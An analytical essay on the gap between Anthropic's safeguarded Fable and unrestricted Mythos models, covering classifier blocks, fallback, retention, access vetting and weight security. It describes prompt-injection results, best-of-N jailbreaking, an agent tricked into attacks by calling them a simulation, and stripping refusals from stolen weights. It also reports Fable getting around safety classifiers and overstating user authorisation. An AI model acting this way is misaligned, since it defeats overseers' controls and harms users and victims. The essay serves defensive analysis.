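Anthropic publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1. The model's classifiers fired consistently in all the cyber capability tests. Most products then pass the request to Opus 4.8, so the company concludes that Fable's performance is nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 wrote a working exploit in 8.8% of trials.

With that figure for the public configuration, the gap without an attacker is 88.4 − 8.8 = 79.6 points for version 5 and 98.0 − 8.8 = 89.2 points for version 5.1. The gap could be wider in practice, because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards and developers who haven't turned on fallback get no answer. If a blocked user gets nothing useful, the gap for version 5.1 is 98 points.

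The gap grew by 9.6 points between the two versions entirely because Mythos became better at writing exploits. The estimate for the public product, P(e), stayed at 8.8%. A wide gap is therefore not in itself a sign of safety, and for the public P(e) matters more than the gap.

The 8.8% is also an inference. Anthropic could run the Firefox test on Fable with fallback turned on and report the result, which might be higher than Opus 4.8's own score because Fable does some of the work before the safeguards trigger.

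### Work done before the block

The best evidence of the gap's size is Anthropic's test of Fable 5's safeguards on V8 exploits, which used ExploitBench. The safeguards flagged all but three of the 410 runs, so even if those three had ended in a full exploit, the success rate would be only 0.7%. Nobody was trying to avoid detection, however, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is when an attacker tries to.

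The classifier took an average of 27 turns to raise a flag, which is a little surprising because the task is to build an exploit, and Anthropic wants Fable to block that. The classifier may give more weight to what the model has done than to what it was asked to do, or the benchmark's instructions may sound like ordinary engineering.

At 27 turns, a run has used 9% of the benchmark's standard limit of 300. The value of those turns to an attacker depends on how many stages of the attack Fable completes. In an earlier analysis of the benchmark, Anthropic found that every language model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage, which is building reusable ways to read and change memory inside V8's sandbox. Escaping that sandbox is much harder still. If Fable spends its 27 turns reading code, compiling it and causing a crash,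 an attacker gets nothing that a weaker model couldn't provide.

But some runs may have been flagged much later than the average. If half the runs were flagged at turn 4 and half at turn 50, the average would still be 27, and an attacker could keep only the most advanced result. A stronger model may also complete more steps than a weaker one in the same number of turns. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the highest step Fable had completed in each run when the safeguards flagged it.

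The same figures would show how much Fable's early work helps the fallback model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over the existing conversation, including any code and notes Fable has produced. These help little if Fable has only triggered the flaw, since Opus 4.8 can do that itself, but they could help a lot if Fable has already built the tools for the next stage.

Blocking late is worse in a live intrusion than in exploit writing. An unfinished exploit usually does no damage, so a block at turn 27 can prevent all the harm. By then, an agent inside someone's network may already have copied data or deleted backups, which a block can't undo.

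### OpenAI's completion rates

OpenAI publishes a comparison that looks similar but measures something else. Its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate is the share of requests that a model will respond to when asked for help with advanced work, such as combining several exploits, getting around a login or gaining extra privileges on a system. OpenAI reported these results in August 2026:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
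|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One of its published examples asks for a Mac program that decrypts Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and so did Sol at both levels of access.

The 93.5-point difference between the top and bottom rows isn't comparable to Anthropic's 89.2 points on the Firefox test, although the two numbers are close. OpenAI's figure measures how often the model completes a request, even if the exploit doesn't work, whereas the Firefox test counts only working exploits. The 1.5% comes from requests as written, without jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how much a jailbreak could raise the rate.

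OpenAI's other results show that Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber differ far more in what they agree to do than in what they can do. With Blue access, Sol completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests, yet it beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench and lost to it on ExploitGym. Sol must have been willing to write exploits on ExploitBench, so it apparently refuses such work in one form and does it in another. A 98% refusal rate on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of what a persistent user could obtain.

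Only the two Sol rows compare what appears to be the same model, and their scores differ by just half a point because Sol itself is trained to refuse. The safeguards outside the model may still matter a lot when someone talks it out of refusing, which this test doesn't cover. By contrast, Anthropic's gap must come almost entirely from its blocking system rather than from trained refusals, since Mythos 5.1 wrote exploits in 98% of Firefox trials with that system off.

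### Points lost on ordinary work

Blocks also create a gap on tasks where Anthropic doesn't want one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 long technical tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and GPU performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's launch page for version 5.1, quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). The difference of 5.1 points amounts to three or four tasks.

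paddo, a technology blogger, puts the standard error at about two points per model and concludes that the difference is real. The scores alone don't quite establish that. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and 5.1 points would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance, which is about 5.5. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence, because the company could see where blocks occurred. Its footnote attributes the difference to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. That wording suggests the test used an older version of the safeguards, in which case the product that customers received may have lost less.

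paddo thinks the classifier reacted to work on GPU code and proof software, though the footnote as quoted doesn't identify the tasks. The blogger also describes an earlier case. When Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent, and a rerun by an outside benchmark, BridgeBench, indicated that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

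The measured loss depends on how the tester scores a blocked task. On two other tests, OSWorld (using a computer through its screen) and AutomationBench (business workflows), Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. This scoring is accurate for a developer who hasn't turned on fallback to another model, but it overstates the loss for someone using Anthropic's apps, where Opus 4.8 would have taken over and might have finished the task.

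The unwanted gap looks much smaller in the current version. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The 0.7-point difference must come from the safeguards or from chance. The earlier gap of 5.1 points was measured on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the improvement is uncertain, but fewer blocks on harmless work should have narrowed the gap.

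### Prompt injection through the fallback model

Fallback can also make users easier to attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, in the hope that the agent will obey it. The victim is the person using the model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with fallback turned on, and in several tests the successful attacks came mostly or entirely through the older model:

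| Test of Fable 5.1, without extra protection against injections | Attacks that succeeded when Fable answered | Attacks that succeeded when a fallback model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks | 4 of 5,471 (0.07%) | 1 of 1,653 (0.06%) |
| Coding, Gray Swan's earlier automated attacker | 0 of 369 | 9.77% |
| Coding, Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker | 0 of 2,826 | About 89% |
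| Web browsing | 8 attempts (about 0.9%) | 21 attempts (about 12%) |

The 89% and the browsing percentages can be calculated from Anthropic's published totals. The browsing test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. A fallback occurred in about 16% of the 1,100 attempts, or roughly 176, and those produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Twenty of them were against Opus 4.8.

In the coding test with the earlier attacker, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests, so the result reported for Fable was almost entirely a result for Opus 4.8. The classifier probably treats an instruction to steal data or run a suspicious command as a cyberattack, and then sends the conversation to Opus 4.8, which is more likely than Fable to obey the instruction.

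The comparison probably exaggerates Fable's advantage. Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker on older Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, so the attacks may work better against Opus 4.8. The classifier's selection of attacks also isn't random, and if it passes the most blatant ones to Opus 4.8 and leaves Fable the weaker ones, Fable will look more resistant than it is. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses attacks that worked on many models, the fallback made no difference.

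Customers also have more protection than the models had in these tests. Separate probes check for injected instructions before the model acts. They cut the stronger attacker's overall success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest rate among the four Claude models tested. With Anthropic's full set of protections in the browsing test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, and one succeeded against Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

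paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the combined product. That is fair for the coding tests, but Anthropic can't fix it just by choosing a newer fallback. With Opus 5, which scored 52.4% on the Firefox test, the gap for version 5.1 could fall from 89.2 points to 45.6, unless Opus 5's own safeguards stepped in. It isn't reliably harder to manipulate either, since the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts when Opus 5 was the main model. The ideal fallback would be poor at hacking and good at resisting manipulation, and older models tend to be poor at both.

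### Fallback and misaligned behaviour

In June, Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because both used the same underlying model. By September, it had tested the whole system for version 5.1 and found Fable slightly less aligned than Mythos. In this automated audit, other AI models ran about 720 investigations of each configuration, looking for behaviour such as deception or helping with misuse.

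Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models answering some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The gap is negative for those requests. Mythos refuses them, but the Fable classifier blocks them before the model can refuse and passes them to Opus 4.8, which helps.

The help is less dangerous because it comes from a weaker model. Anthropic notes that scores this low mostly reflect a willingness to give slight assistance. On forbidden hacking, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Fable, as one would expect, because it ran without the cyber classifiers.

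Anthropic's June prediction may have been reasonable at the time. The company had found similar levels of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so mixing their answers should have changed little. Mythos 5.1 then improved on Mythos 5, but the cyber fallback stayed the same. Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8, so this side effect could grow if the main model keeps improving.

Blocks can also change how the main model behaves. In less than 0.01% of the internal work that Anthropic monitored, Fable 5.1 got around restrictions to finish a user's task. Some of these cases involved safety classifiers that the model treated as unfair, and it sometimes overstated what the user had authorised.

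Blocking without a fallback would stop Opus 4.8 from answering requests that Fable would refuse, and would close the route that most successful injections took. But users of Anthropic's apps would lose the help that makes such a wide safety margin tolerable.

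## Keeping the gap in place after release

Someone may find a jailbreak months after Fable has passed its tests, and someone who steals a vetted customer's Mythos login doesn't need one. To maintain the gap, Anthropic therefore has to monitor how people use Fable and control who gets Mythos. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had the limited goal of making universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale.

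### Thirty days of stored traffic

Some attacks can be detected only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one works. If each version has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 versions give a 95% chance of at least one success. A single failed version looks like any other blocked request, but hundreds of near-copies from one account are easy to recognise.

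A case from August 2026 also suggests why comparing sessions helps. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), hackers convinced the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies. One such session might pass for a training exercise, but seven sessions aimed at different real companies would look much more suspicious.

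Anthropic can compare requests only if it stores them. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts to Fable and Mythos, and their answers, for 30 days. It already stored conversations on its consumer plans, so the new rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which it had stored nothing. Automated systems search the stored traffic for signs of misuse. Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer but normally deletes the rest on schedule, so if an attacker works slowly enough, the early requests may be deleted before the later ones arrive.

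An invented example shows how much depends on linking one attempt to the next. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and each step escapes notice with probability 0.9. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.1216, or about 12%

But an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a much better chance that at least one goes unnoticed:

1 − (1 − 0.1216)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73

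If Anthropic bans the attacker the first time it notices anything, and the ban holds, the chance stays at 12%. If the attacker returns with a new account half the time, the chance rises to about 22%, still far below 73%.

Neither the steps nor the attempts are actually independent. If all 20 steps were either noticed or missed together, for example, a single attempt would go unnoticed 90% of the time.

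### The privacy objection

Anthropic has admitted that data retention causes problems with its customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers pushed back against it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring is now closely linked to potential government visibility. A government can demand a conversation only if Anthropic has stored it.

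In reply, Anthropic points to its controls. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, for example after an automated system flags it, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic also promised not to train new models on the data. These measures address concerns about curious employees and commercial use fairly well. They do less to address concerns about governments, because Anthropic doesn't delete data that the law requires it to keep.

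In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the stored data in cloud systems they control while automated monitoring still examines every conversation. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that this protects customers just as well as zero data retention would, while still letting it police misuse. Help Net Security reported that the feature was in private beta in November with customers including Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe.

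According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible businesses a temporary exemption that lets them use Fable internally without retention. The classifiers still check their traffic in real time, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. Anthropic presumably considers these customers low-risk, but anyone who broke into one of their accounts would also leave fewer records.

### Bans, reports and retraining

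A ban removes only one account. Anyone can sign up for Fable, so a ban is only as effective as the obstacles to opening another account, such as finding a new means of payment. Retraining the classifier does more because it blocks a technique on every account at once, including those of attackers Anthropic has never noticed.

Before Anthropic can retrain against a jailbreak, it has to learn of it, through its own monitoring or from outside researchers. In mid-2026 it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also has a standing bug bounty for model safety, which researchers apply to join. A bounty gives someone who finds a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of using or selling it. This works best for jailbreaks that earn criminals little, because one that unlocked Mythos-level exploits might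 be worth more to a criminal group than any reward Anthropic would pay.

Speed matters because attackers can use the technique until the repair is in place. In June, 19 days passed between Amazon's calls to officials and Anthropic's announcement of a new classifier. This is a poor guide to normal repair times because Fable was offline for most of that period and Anthropic was negotiating with the government. Since then, Anthropic has promised to start deploying defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

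### Who can use Mythos 5.2

Access to Mythos has widened quickly. Project Glasswing had roughly 200 partners after its expansion in June, according to Help Net Security. In October Anthropic reorganised its programme for vetted security workers into three tiers and added Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms, which cover Mythos 5.2:

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Users | Target time for a decision |
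|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | Up to 25 | None |

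Independent bug hunters can now apply for Mythos on an ordinary paid plan. They need a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Red Team applicants have to show more. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A company's own red team has to document its security programme and show that its members have the relevant skills. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, which helps honest applicants with poor paperwork but also gives impostors another try.

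Mythos now has three access tiers, all using the same weights, instead of a single restricted configuration. A Defense Access customer is not permitted to develop exploits for attack, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block even permitted work. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. Tests of Mythos with its safeguards off therefore probably overstate what a Defense Access customer can do. Measuring the gap accurately would require a separate figure for each tier.

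### Stolen accounts and dishonest customers

Each new customer adds a login that someone could steal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vetted organisation has an independent 0.1% chance per year of a thief using its access. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000.

Anthropic tries to reduce the risk per customer. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use an account, so anyone who copies the key can use the account too. In Anthropic's developer console, keys for the Defense Access tier must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier won't allow API keys at all. It will also require phishing-resistant logins, so a password stolen through a fake website won't be enough to get in. The two higher tiers already require both measures, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing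 network connections, and background checks.

The console can enforce the rules on keys by keeping a project inactive until it meets them. Anthropic asks the customer to attest that many of the other controls are in place. A careless organisation could attest to controls it hasn't put in place, and a thief who takes over an approved employee's computer may get past several of them at once.

The most serious public allegation of a leak came in June, when Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. The suspicion is hard to judge from outside. If it was correct, it would matter whether the organisation used a login, which Anthropic can shut off, or obtained the weights, which Anthropic cannot take back.

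A vetted customer may also misuse its own account. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to confirm that someone with authority over the target has approved each test in advance, but it again relies on the customer's word. By default, approval covers only work on the customer's own systems and independent bug research. A company needs separate permission to serve clients, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme for doing so without that permission.

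To catch what vetting misses, Anthropic requires data retention throughout the programme and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations. However, organisations with an exemption from retention can also use the restricted models for internal work without having their data retained, so some customers with the weakest blocks may leave the fewest records. These exemptions should be easier to justify for Fable than for Mythos, since someone who steals access to a Mythos account can do more harm.

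### Results without direct access

Another way to help defenders is to give them Mythos's findings without access to the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Claude Security removes most of that control because the user only selects a code repository to scan and has nowhere to type a request for an exploit.

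The scan doesn't give the user access to Mythos for any other task. To repair a flaw, the user opens Anthropic's coding tool, which runs whatever models the organisation already has access to, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on similar terms. It now accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

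A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the service for code that customers own, but a customer might download open-source code and scan it for flaws to exploit. The extra danger is probably modest, because Fable already lets everyone search source code. The customer also controls the code that Mythos reads and could hide instructions in it. Anthropic says that, for products of this kind, it and its partners have measures to check that the model stays within its intended task.

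### Who is left out

Vetting also raises a question of fairness. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security company with verified access, told SecurityBrief US that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". In June, Chris Boehm of Zero Networks welcomed the release of Fable, telling Help Net Security that a capability only 200 organisations had would barely help the industry.

Lambert and Boehm both work for companies that sell security products. Lambert's point holds for open-weight models, which criminals can use without permission, but to get Mythos-level help from Anthropic they need a jailbreak, a stolen account or a false identity. Boehm's objection has been somewhat weaker since October, because individuals and small organisations can now apply.

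Some defenders will still fail vetting for reasons they can't change. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the applicant's legal environment, whether someone could divert the capability, and whether anyone could compel the applicant to share access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A hospital in a country with an intrusive government might therefore be denied access because of its location. Existing Glasswing members, meanwhile, move into the top tier without a new review for current models.

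Anthropic has a reasonable security argument for considering these risks, since a government that can force a hospital to hand over its login can also use Mythos. Some of the people Anthropic turns away may be able to use Claude Security or partners' products, but these offer fixed tasks, and a hospital under attack may need to ask its own questions. An independent appeal against refusals would make the process fairer without requiring Anthropic to lower its standards.

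### How the gap shrinks without a jailbreak

Anthropic's own product decisions can narrow the gap. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the cyber fallback could roughly halve the gap on the Firefox test, and Anthropic has a reason to switch eventually because keeping an ageing model running costs money. Relaxing a policy also narrows the gap, as it did for searches of source code.

Anthropic also has to retrain the probe for each new model, and attacks that failed on the old model may succeed on the new one. Coverage can differ even among models on sale at the same time. In September Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5, another of its public models, missed some prohibited searches for flaws in binaries.

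An attacker will use whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak. Mediasat reports that Anthropic, in a footnote, rated Mythos 5.2 roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on cyber tests other than finding published flaws. Opus 5.5 is also on general sale, with its own safeguards. If someone jailbreaks Opus 5.5, strong safeguards on Fable will do little to prevent many attacks. The blogger thezvi describes the two models' cyber safeguards as similar, which is somewhat reassuring.

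Better rival models make the gap less valuable without changing its size. Suppose Mythos can complete 90% of a set of attacks, Fable 10%, and the best freely available model 20%. If the free model can complete 70% a year later, the gap between Mythos and Fable is still 80 points, but a full jailbreak of Fable adds only 20 points to what an attacker could do with the free model, down from 70. Fable's safeguards would still block as many defenders but deny attackers much less, so relaxing them would be easier to justify.

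It is hard to measure how close rivals are. Anthropic lists CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two scores come from different tasks.

Competitors can also catch up by distillation, which can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic had earlier reported that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. The cyber classifiers should keep most exploits out of that data, but ordinary programming answers may also teach skills useful for hacking. In the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, harmless answers passed on dangerous chemistry skills in a similar way.

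### Keeping the weights on the servers

All these measures depend on the weights staying on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers, and could remove most of its refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies, which takes far less computing power than the original training. Anthropic could no longer see the traffic or ban the user, and retraining its classifiers would have no effect on the stolen copy.

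A drawback of sharing weights between the two products is that anyone who steals Fable also steals Mythos. Serving Fable to the public through Anthropic and three large cloud companies probably requires running the weights on many more machines than a few thousand vetted users would need. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber separately, so it could in principle keep that model on a smaller and better-guarded set of servers.

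A thief would still need enough AI chips to run a very large model. This rules out most ordinary criminals but not a government or a large company. A government is also the attacker most likely to succeed in stealing the model.

### Tamper-resistant open weights

Developers who publish their weights give up this control from the start, so some researchers are trying to build protection into the weights. In one approach, they simulate an attack during training by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples, and they adjust the original so that this fine-tuning works less well. But a real attacker can choose examples or training settings that the simulation did not cover.

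Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data appears to have a more lasting effect than suppressing it afterwards. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested also resisted retraining well, though they were tested against far less of it.

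These methods make recovering a capability harder, but not impossible. They are also better suited to biology than to hacking, as Moonshot's limited success with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests.

Mythos has to keep its cybersecurity skills for vetted users, so tamper-resistant training could at most make its refusals harder to remove. Someone who stole the model and had plenty of computing power and time could keep trying different ways to remove them without risking an account ban.
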